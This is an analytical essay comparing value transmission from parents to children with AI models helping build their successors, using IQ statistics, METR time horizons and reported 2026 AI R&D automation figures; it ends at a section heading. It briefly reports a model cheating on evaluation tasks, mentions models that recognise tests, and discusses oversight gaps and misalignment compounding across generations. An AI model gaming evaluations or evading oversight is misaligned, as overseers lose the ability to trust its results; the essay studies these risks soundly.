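# Human heirs and AI successors: does the record of passing on values hold when the heir is far more capable at everything?

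## What can parents and children tell us about AI systems that build their successors?

Parents and teachers hand their work, property and standards to children and pupils, who quite often surpass them at something that matters to both. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun a similar succession. They use their current models to help build more capable ones, and they want the new models to keep the old ones' standards of conduct. It is unclear how far experience with families and schools applies here, because an AI heir might come to exceed its maker at nearly everything, which the children of healthy parents hardly ever do.

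An elder is a person, group or AI system that passes on values, and an heir is whoever receives them. An AI heir is usually called a successor. A handoff is one step in which an elder shapes an heir and then hands over work or authority to it. Values are the standards and aims that guide an agent's choices, and we judge them by what the agent does as well as what it says. For example, a son who praises thrift but is always in debt has not inherited thrift. Value drift is a change in values from one generation to the next that the elders did not intend.

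### How one model helps to make the next

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers make one in two main stages. The first is pretraining, in which a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal and can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well, but has no settled way of behaving.

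The second stage trains behaviour, mostly through reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches the company's models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Skills and standards of conduct are therefore trained in much the same way. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper, a critic of the AI companies, divides the stage into three steps: feedback from people, which teaches a model how humans like to communicate, then practice in virtual environments for programming and mathematics, then further training on particular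 data sets and tasks.

Earlier models take part at several of these points. They write some of the example conversations and practice problems that a new model trains on. They also grade its answers, which is probably the most direct way one model's standards reach another, because the new model learns to do whatever the grader rewards. If the grader is lenient about flattery, the new model will tend to flatter, even though nobody chose that outcome. Models also write software for the training process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

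According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Lines of code are a crude measure, as the company admits, and writing code to somebody else's plan is very different from deciding what a successor should be like.

AI models already design some of the experiments in AI research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) worked on an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic also tested its models on 129 moments from real research sessions, chosen because the researcher had taken a detour. The models saw only the work up to that point and suggested the next step. A separate Claude, which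 could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. For now, people seem to keep a real advantage in deciding which questions are worth asking.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, up from none in February, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Leading a task here means completing most of it from a general instruction, with people supervising. No part of the work was fully autonomous. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, then had one set of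 Claude models study how staff and AI carried them out and another assign the level of automation. Because Claude models rated Claude's own work, the 26% is best read as a rough figure, though the rise since February is steep.

In an 11-week outside assessment, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

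### Why people look to families

No other kind of succession has a record comparable to that of parents and children. A useful precedent needs agents who deliberately shape other agents and then give way to them. Dog breeders shape dogs, but dogs do not replace them. Evolution shaped human beings, who have since diverged in some respects from what it selected for (contraception is the stock example), but evolution is not an agent and had no standards to pass on. Firms, churches and states outlive their founders and are good evidence, but they pass things on through people, so they are part of the human record anyway. Thinkers who agree on little else have drawn on the comparison with parents and children. The economist Robin Hanson regards AIs as descendants of humanity, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has cited a mother and her baby as a case in which the weaker party sways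 the stronger.

The capability gap between an heir and an elder, meaning how much better the heir performs, has a size and a breadth. For example, a violin pupil may outplay his teacher but still call her before he signs a lease, because she is much better with money. The size of the gap is how much better he plays, and its breadth is the number of domains in which he is ahead, which is one in this case. Her say over his finances is an example of residual authority, which is whatever say an elder keeps over an heir who has surpassed them.

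When an heir surpasses an elder in more areas, this mainly threatens the heir's reasons to listen. Suppose a son who already plays music better than his mother also becomes slightly better than she is with money, at judging character, and at everything else she might advise him on. He no longer has a practical reason to call her. If he instead pulls further ahead only in music, this mainly threatens her ability to judge his playing. He may still call her about a lease, but once she can't hear when he is cutting corners, she loses oversight of his playing, where oversight means a weaker party checking and correcting a stronger party's work.

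### Four features of the human case

The gap in ability between parents and children is usually small. A daughter may earn more than her parents and know more chemistry, but they can follow most of what she does and can often tell when something is wrong. When an elder can't follow an heir's work, it becomes hard to tell good work from work that only looks good. In an early sign of strain, Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, though more because of the volume of code than its difficulty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worries about difficulty. Piper quotes him as writing that results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

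The gaps in ability between parents and children are also uneven, as with the violinist. The same is true of AI at present. Claude already outdoes skilled researchers at making a small training program run faster, but Anthropic still finds large shortfalls in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The breadth of AI's advantage is therefore still fairly similar to the human case, though it is unclear how long that will last. Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire.

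Parent and child also have a shared architecture, meaning that they learn and generalise in similar ways. They have in common hunger, fear, attachment and a brain that develops along similar lines, so a child can take a handful of examples and extend them more or less as the parent would. A mother who tells her son not to take other children's toys does not have to add that the rule covers their coats. A language model learns its standards from text and scores rather than through a childhood, and it could satisfy every example its trainers thought of while extending them in a way that no person would. Learning from human writing may narrow this difference a good deal, but how much is an empirical question that the history of families cannot settle.

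Finally, human generations turn over slowly. Each takes something like 25 or 30 years, the elder is more capable for much of that time, and the two then usually live side by side for decades. This gives people time to notice values drifting, and grandparents and schools time to push back. AI models can be replaced within months. Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then Opus 4.6, and by April 2026 it was Claude Mythos Preview. But unlike a grandparent who has died, an old model can still be consulted, because a company can store it and run it again whenever it likes.

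### Two handoffs

People who discuss "AI successors" often conflate the handoff from people to AI with the handoff from one AI generation to the next. In the first, the elders are human, the heirs have a different kind of mind, and the gap in capability could become both large and broad. Developers who want to preserve human authority try to make models corrigible, meaning willing to let those in charge correct them, retrain them or switch them off. Hanson's account of AIs as descendants and Hinton's analogy of a mother and baby both concern the first handoff.

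When one AI model shapes the next, the successor is likely to resemble it closely, since the same company typically builds both with similar methods and much of the same text. The gap in capability between one model and the next may be modest, but there may be many generations. People are roughly in the position of grandparents, having shaped the model that now shapes its successor. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors unaided. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, argues that systems could become capable of this in the near future. Kaplan writes that the field must avoid it if it comes without human oversight.

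People might fail to give the first model the standards they intended, and successors that faithfully inherited its standards would then preserve the mistake. Or people might succeed, but the standards could be lost gradually as each model builds the next. Anthropic describes this second kind of danger when it warns that the rare misalignment in present models (conduct that departs from what their makers intended) could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

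In practice, the handoff from humans to AI overlaps with the handoff from one AI to the next. At Anthropic in 2026, the staff and Claude acted together as the elder, and their shares of the work were shifting by the month. In an opinion piece, Piper argues from the companies' stated plans that they mean to continue this shift until people mostly read AI-written reports and the present generation of models makes key decisions about the next. If she is right, the human handoff will happen largely through the AI one, as people stop making decisions that models have started to make.

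### What it takes for a precedent to predict

A long record supports a prediction about a new case only if the mechanism that produced the record still operates there. If most children of honest parents grow up honest, one possible explanation is that honest parents are good at catching lies, so their children never gain by lying. This mechanism stops working once the heir can lie without detection, and honest children who would have been caught are no evidence about an heir who wouldn't be. Another possible explanation is that children form the habit of honesty early and later come to think of themselves as honest people. That mechanism might survive a very large gap in ability, provided the heir forms habits in something like the way a child does. The same record fits both explanations, but they give opposite predictions for a very capable heir.

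Human families differ in how far children surpass their parents and in how many domains, so family history can show whether children who surpass their parents by more keep fewer of their values. But everyone in these families has a human mind, and the time between generations varies little. More family history would therefore not help much in showing how a different kind of mind or a faster succession affects the passing on of values. That evidence has to come mainly from experiments on AI models.

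A failure in families does not automatically carry over to AI systems either. Developers can copy an AI successor before they change it, test it with thousands of staged temptations and retrain it if they dislike what they find. Parents have never had such tools, so the human record offers no evidence of how well they work, though they may work badly on a model that recognises a test.

The breaking point is the size or breadth of the capability gap beyond which the human record no longer predicts which values an heir will keep. There is little reason to expect just one, because it depends on what sustains those values. If honesty depends on the elder's ability to catch lies, it should fail once the heir can lie without being caught. Honesty that comes from early habit might last through a much larger gap, or it might fail at once in an heir that never had anything like a childhood.

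## How far do human heirs outstrip their elders?

Intelligence tests are the most convenient measure of the capability gap between human parents and children, because researchers have tested both in many families. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. Test-makers give the test to a large sample, then scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

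How often a child far outscores a parent depends on the correlation between their scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The classic figures come from the psychologists Bouchard and McGue, who pooled family studies in 1981. Lalumière's *Behavioural Genetics* lists their correlations as 0.42 for parents and children living together, 0.22 for those living apart, and 0.47 for siblings raised in the same home.

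Later estimates are similar or lower. *IQ and Family Background* (Björklund, Eriksson and Jäntti, 2009) found a correlation of 0.347 between the scores of Swedish fathers and sons on the military's enlistment test. *The heritability of IQ from an adoption study* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) describes research on 486 families, in which parents' scores correlated at 0.42 with those of their grown biological children but at 0.10 with those of children they had adopted as babies. *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations* (Heiskanen, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations of 0.14 to 0.24 between parents' and children's overall performance on the same computer tests, taken by 6,486 people from three generations of Finnish families. Short computer tests are probably noisier than a full IQ test, which would lower these correlations.

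### The chance of a 30-point lead

Suppose that parents and children both average 100, with a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.42. Subtract each parent's score from the child's. The average difference is zero, since as many children fall below their parents as rise above them. The variance of the difference (the square of its standard deviation) is the child's variance plus the parent's, minus twice the part they share:

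15² + 15² − 2 × 0.42 × 15² = 261

The standard deviation of the difference between parent and child is 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.42)), or about 16 points. A 30-point lead is therefore 1.86 standard deviations above the average difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 3% of children lead a given parent by 30 points or more.

This result doesn't depend much on which correlation is right. The Swedish correlation gives 4%, and the Finnish one, 0.2, gives nearly 6%. Even if parent and child were no more alike than strangers, the share would be only 8%. The gaps are small mainly because the range of human ability is narrow, and family resemblance narrows them further. Measurement error also makes the gaps look larger than they are. If a tenth of the variation in scores is noise, only about 2% of children have a true lead of 30 points.

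Large leads are also much more common among the children of low-scoring parents. With a correlation of 0.42, the children of a parent who scores 130 average about 113, because the children of exceptional parents tend to score closer to the average. Only about one in ten outscores that parent, and about one in 4,000 does so by 30 points or more. If the parent scores 70, about 18% of the children lead by at least 30 points. The human record therefore contains very few cases in which an exceptionally able elder has a far more able heir. This is a real weakness in the precedent, because the elder in the AI case is a company's most capable model, and the company expects the next model to beat it.

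### Rising scores

Average IQ scores rose from one generation to the next for most of the twentieth century, though the calculation so far treats the two generations as equal on average. The rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put it at about three points a decade, which comes to seven or eight points over 25 years.

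A rise of seven points shifts the distribution of differences up by seven without changing its spread. About 8% of children then lead by 30 points or more, because they need to be only 23 points above the average difference to do so.

| Child's lead over a given parent | Generations equal on average | Seven-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 50% | 67% |
| 15 points or more | 18% | 31% |
| 30 points or more | 3% | 8% |
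| 45 points or more | 0.3% | 0.9% |

IQ scores rose much faster in some countries. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* mentions gains of seven or eight points a decade. If that pace lasted a generation, around a quarter of children would score at least 30 points higher than a given parent. But these figures apply a national average to individual families, and *It Runs in the Family* notes that few researchers have looked for the Flynn effect within families.

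The rise has since reversed in some places. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and a wider synthesis that found them in 13 countries on four continents. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary began to drop sharply. Finnish conscripts' scores began to fall after 1997, and Danish conscripts' scores in the early 2000s. If scores fell by three points over a generation, the share of children with a 30-point lead would drop to about 2%.

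Researchers dispute whether the Flynn effect made people more able in general. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common general ability, or *g*. If the Flynn effect were simply a rise in *g*, scores should have risen most on the parts of an IQ test that reflect *g* most strongly.

*To g or Not to g?* tests this prediction on 1,187 children aged 7 to 15, whom researchers followed between 1957 and 1999 using three versions of the same test. Gains varied widely between parts of the test and did not closely follow *g*. Non-verbal scores rose more than predicted and verbal scores less. A smaller study, *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, covers Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. Between 1992 and 2016, their verbal fluency rose by about 0.3 IQ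 points a year, while their scores on verbal analogies fell at about the same rate. Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann (2010), in *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise*, also describe the gains as erratic across countries and kinds of ability.

Much of the rise, then, probably reflects practice at particular kinds of thinking that schools and modern jobs reward. The same caution applies to the decline. One group of researchers attributes the Norwegian drop partly to people's reliance on digital tools for sums and to outdated vocabulary tests. A conscript who doesn't recognise his grandfather's words isn't necessarily worse with language. For general ability, 3% is probably closer to the truth than 8%, though the evidence doesn't show how much of the seven points to count.

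### Where elders still lead

IQ scores leave out the effects of age because they compare each person with others born at about the same time. When a mother and her daughter work on the same problem on the same day, their difference in age can matter a good deal, and it gives each of them an advantage at different things.

Mental speed peaks decades before knowledge of words. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* compares age groups on the WAIS-5, the latest edition of a standard IQ test for adults. Speed on simple tasks declines steadily from the early twenties, while verbal comprehension peaks between 45 and 54 and stays fairly level until the early seventies. A 25-year-old with a 52-year-old mother is therefore likely to be faster than she is but know fewer words. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts the peak at age 22 for executive function (planning and self-control), 28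 for memory of events and 34 for working memory, which holds information in mind during a task.

Researchers disagree about the order in which abilities decline. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pools data on 14,389 adults, reports that memory starts to decline after 50, and attention, language and several other abilities in the early thirties. But in the Finnish families, memory peaked before the age of 20. The word "memory" covers quite different tasks, which may explain some of the conflict.

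The Finnish study allows a more direct comparison, because all three generations took the same tests and their scores were not adjusted for age. Heiskanen and colleagues report results in standard deviations, which I have converted to points on an IQ-style scale. The grown children, aged 25 to 37, had a modest lead over their parents' generation, aged 41 to 56, of about 12 points in learning and memory and 8 in working memory. The parents were about 2 points ahead in information processing, a test of sustained attention in which people watch a rapid stream of digits for certain sequences.

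The gap between the middle generation and its own parents was much larger. The grandparents were aged 59 to 92, and the middle generation led them by about 24 points in learning and memory, 18 in working memory and 22 in information processing. This happened even though the researchers had excluded anyone with diagnosed cognitive impairment. Not all of the gap comes from ageing, since the grandparents had about four years less schooling. But it is large and covers all three areas, which makes ordinary old age the closest that most families come to the kind of gap people expect from AI. It usually opens long after the elders have finished raising their heirs. (Some families meet a broad gap while the children are still young, as when parents move to a country whose language only the children master.)

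The pattern is similar for practical skills. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* summarises a study by Koster and colleagues of about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places. Hunting skill peaked in the early thirties and then stayed fairly flat through adulthood. Some groups peak later. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, according to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, hunters encounter game most often in their mid-twenties, but their kill rates peak at about 39, so killing an animal takes longer to learn than finding one.

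A 20-year-old hunter is thus well short of his peak and may need another decade or more to catch up with his father, who has lost little skill by his late forties. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* reports that age patterns in the hunting data varied widely within and between societies, and only 7% of the observations came from people under 20. The father's lead over his young son is therefore less certain than the long plateau in hunting skill later in life.

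### Do heirs lead only in particular domains?

Human abilities are correlated, so an heir who surpasses his elders in one area is more likely to surpass them in others. A son with a much better memory than his father's, for example, will probably also be somewhat better at reasoning. It is therefore too simple to say that human heirs surpass their elders only in isolated areas.

A rough model shows how much this matters. Take ten abilities and ignore age and rising scores, so that a child is equally likely to be ahead or behind in each. If the abilities were unrelated, the chance of leading a given parent in all ten would be one in 1,024. Now suppose instead that any two of them correlate at 0.5, a round figure in the usual range for parts of an IQ test, and that parent and child resemble each other equally in all ten. The chance rises to one in 11. (The child's ten leads then behave like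 ten random draws, each measured against the same eleventh draw, and the child leads everywhere only if the eleventh is the lowest.)

Perhaps 9% of children would be ahead of a given parent in all ten abilities, though many of their leads would be tiny. About one child in 8,500 would lead by 30 points or more in all ten. The abilities in the Finnish tests seem to be less closely correlated than the model assumes, since a single common factor explained only 18% of the variation in scores. That analysis included many detailed measures, such as counts of particular errors, so it probably understates the correlation between broad abilities. If the correlation is weaker than the model assumes, leads in all ten would be even rarer than these estimates.

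In most families, therefore, heirs surpass their elders only in particular domains. There are plenty of exceptions in which the heir is slightly more capable across the board, but the human record contains almost no cases of an heir who is far more capable across the board than an elder still in their prime.

The model also covers only abilities that tests measure. It leaves out contacts, reputation, experience of a trade and knowledge of how a particular family or firm works, all of which tend to build up with age. A parent whose child outscores her on all ten tests may still have good advice to give.

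### What IQ cannot show

The 30-point lead in these examples shows how two people rank but doesn't measure how much more one of them can do. IQ has no natural zero, so someone who scores 130 is not 30% more intelligent than someone who scores 100. The first person has outscored about 98% of people their age, and the second has outscored 50%.

The same difference in rank can reflect very different amounts. A man taller than 98% of men is only about 8% taller than average, while someone who earns more than 98% of people may earn several times as much as a typical worker. IQ scores alone can't show whether a very able daughter's lead over her father is more like the first case or the second, so they also can't show when he will stop being able to follow her work. Hunting returns are a better measure of the size of a lead, because a count of animals has a true zero and one hunter can bring home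 twice as many as another.

IQ also has an upper limit, because it ranks people against each other. With about eight billion people alive, the highest-ranking person would score roughly 195 on a perfect test. An AI system that outperformed everyone would have no meaningful score, and IQ could not distinguish a system slightly better than the best person from one a thousand times faster. Comparing the gap between human generations with the gap between AI generations therefore requires measures that don't depend on a human ranking, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete or how often it beats its predecessor.

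## How far does each AI generation outstrip the one before?

AI generations have no natural boundary like a human birth, so the gap between them depends on how a generation is defined. The simplest unit is the named release, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. One could also count only new base models, or fixed jumps in ability regardless of product names.

Counting base models hides a lot of progress. Kaplan's article compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text, and by an index that combines results from many tests. According to a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. Most of that gain probably came from the second stage of training, so someone who counts only base models might put all three in one generation, despite the 22-point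 gap. Counting fixed jumps, such as each doubling of ability, has a different drawback, because the gap between generations is then always the same and only the time between them can vary.

The named release is probably the best unit for a study of inherited values, because at each release the company can adjust the model's conduct and then gives the new model work that the old one used to do. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic replaced its best model twice, or about once every two and a half months.

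### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of the gap is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long their successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though it usually works several times faster.

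Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these horizons for Anthropic's models, from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Since 2023 the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days, or grown roughly sevenfold each year. Anthropic's releases are typically two and a half months apart, so at that rate the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 from one release to the next.

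Individual releases vary a lot around that average, and their ranking depends on the measure. Opus 4.6 multiplied the 50% horizon by 2.4 and the 80% horizon by 1.4, while Mythos Preview multiplied them by 1.5 and 2.7. The 80% figures are probably the better guide, because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A new release can also bring no measurable gain. GPT-5.4 came out three months after GPT-5.2, and its horizon was 5.7 hours compared with 5.9 for GPT-5.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

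A sevenfold rise in a year sounds enormous, but it is a rise in the length of tasks. METR's curve can also show how often a successor would do better on the same task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizons in the table imply a β between about 0.4 and 0.55. On tasks that the old model completes half the time, a successor with a horizon 1.5 times as long would succeed 56% to 58% of the time, and a model a full year ahead would succeed 76% to 83% of the time. By this measure, neighbouring releases overlap a great deal in what they can do.

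### How far to trust the horizon

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't alter the ratio between two models' horizons, so it also has little effect on the measured gap between releases.

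Equal ratios between time horizons may still not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Cheating has also made recent models hard to score. METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it broke the rules on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks.

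Real work is messier than a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark forecasts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

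The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the mismatch. If more than a fifth of real research tasks are impossible or badly specified, no model can reach 80% at any length. The mismatch is smaller at a 50% threshold. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working on their own, complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. This is still well below the benchmark figures, so Naam's main point stands. A successor's lead in everyday work may be smaller than its lead on tests.

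### A broader index

A single benchmark can measure the gap between generations only until models get nearly all the answerable questions right. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. GPT-4.1 had little room to improve on GPT-4, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a score much above 93% isn't possible without cheating.

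Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines benchmarks of different difficulty into a Capabilities Index. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores per model, according to *Epoch impact report 2025*. A statistical model puts AI models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154 in November 2025. Aigazine's *AI capability scores jump 89% faster since April 2024* reports that the best index score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from 8 before then.

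Anthropic computes its own version of the index, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts its recent trend at about 29 points a year. With a release every two and a half months, each model would gain about three points over the last at Epoch's rate and six at Anthropic's. Six points is close to the difference between o1 and o3. The earlier Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also fit these figures, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

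The index and the time horizon give similar estimates for the one unusually large step, Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues from index scores that Mythos Preview brought at least half a year of normal progress in two months. METR's 80% time horizon grew 2.7 times, which would normally take about six months.

### Do successors improve at everything?

A single score doesn't measure breadth, and AI abilities have improved at very different rates. Mathematics has been among the fastest to improve. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems designed to be extremely hard, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Scores rose several-fold in the following months.

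Software has improved quickly too, but unevenly. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). Performance varies even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and among tasks of about that length it always completed roughly a third and always failed another third. A successor's higher score may therefore come largely from kinds of task the old model could never do.

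The evidence on research judgement conflicts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

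These results may differ because some answers are easier to check than others. A benchmark score can show which of two research ideas did better, but the worth of a new test is a matter of opinion until people have used it for a while. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so it works best on tasks that are easy to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Whether a successor has good values is also hard to verify, so an AI elder could be excellent at building its heir but much worse at judging how the heir turned out.

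The unevenness extends beyond research. METR found that time horizons in other domains also grow exponentially but differ in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model might complete tasks that take hours in one kind of work but only tasks that take seconds in another.

People still lead AI in some areas, but it is harder to find areas in which an old model clearly leads its successor. For example, GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, which OpenAI released a little later. GPT-4.5's base model was therefore better at predicting text, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index.

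AI is therefore already far ahead of people in some domains and behind them in others, whereas each new AI model is usually slightly ahead of the last on almost everything that companies test. The closest human parallel to the handoff between models is a child who is slightly ahead of a parent in every ability, which happens about one time in 11 under the rough model for families.

### Comparing the human gap with the AI gap

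An IQ lead of 30 points and a time horizon 1.5 times as long are both capability gaps, but one can't be converted into the other, because IQ ranks people against other people and a time horizon measures tasks by the hours of human labour they take. Giving METR's tests to a father and daughter wouldn't solve this, because the results would mostly reflect whether each had trained as a programmer.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI progress has no good scale, even on its own terms. Measuring how much better one model is than another requires a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but one extra point might reflect a trivial gain or a transformative one. If Lewis is right, even "twice as large a gap" has no clear meaning, and the size of a gap can be described only relative to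 a particular test.

Measuring the share of domains in which the elder still leads doesn't require a common unit, only a ranking within each domain. But the share depends on how finely one divides the domains. Someone who counts ten branches of mathematics and one kind of research judgement will get a very different share from someone who counts one of each.

Another measure is the chance that the elder can judge the heir's work correctly. One could give a mother her son's accounts, or an engineer a model's code, with known mistakes in both, and count how many each catches. Catching 70% would mean the same thing in both cases. This measure also matters for values, because an elder who can't tell good work from bad can't tell whether the heir is being honest about it.

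There is little data of this kind. Chan and colleagues note that nobody really knows how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They propose that companies track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation might narrow this gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and don't object to constant monitoring. It might also widen the gap, if researchers become less familiar with their own code or the results rely on mathematics that nobody on the staff understands.

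The time between generations is the easiest thing to compare, because it is measured in the same units for humans and AIs. At one release every two and a half months, about 120 AI generations would fit into one human generation of 25 years.

### Small steps or large ones?

Frequent releases keep the gaps between models small. Two of the unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic scored 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models with the same dates, a difference dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress. A company that hands over work between versions this close together may never face a large gap between successive models, even if progress is rapid.

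Progress could also slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable part of spending on computing power and can't keep growing so fast. Chan and colleagues mention shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real workplaces as other possible causes.

The gaps between AI generations may grow because AI now speeds up the research that improves it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that unreleased models raise the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, so the case for a speed-up is weaker across the industry. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months and considers the risk of further acceleration significant.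 Chan and colleagues add that if research accelerates further, a decision to build the next model could bring a much larger jump in ability than it does today.

How much larger the gap becomes depends on how often companies release new models. Suppose the time horizon doubled every 65 days instead of every 129. If companies released a model every two and a half months, the typical gap would rise from 1.5 times to about 2.2 times. If a company waited a year between releases, perhaps for longer safety tests, the gap would be about 50 times. The public would meet that gap all at once, while staff and older models inside the company might have passed through dozens of intermediate versions, each only slightly better than the last.

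## Why do human heirs keep their elders' values at all?

Children's values resemble their parents' for several reasons, and only some of these depend on the parents being more capable. A daughter far more capable than her father might not trust his advice, for example, but she would still have the temperament she inherited from him.

### How alike are parents and children?

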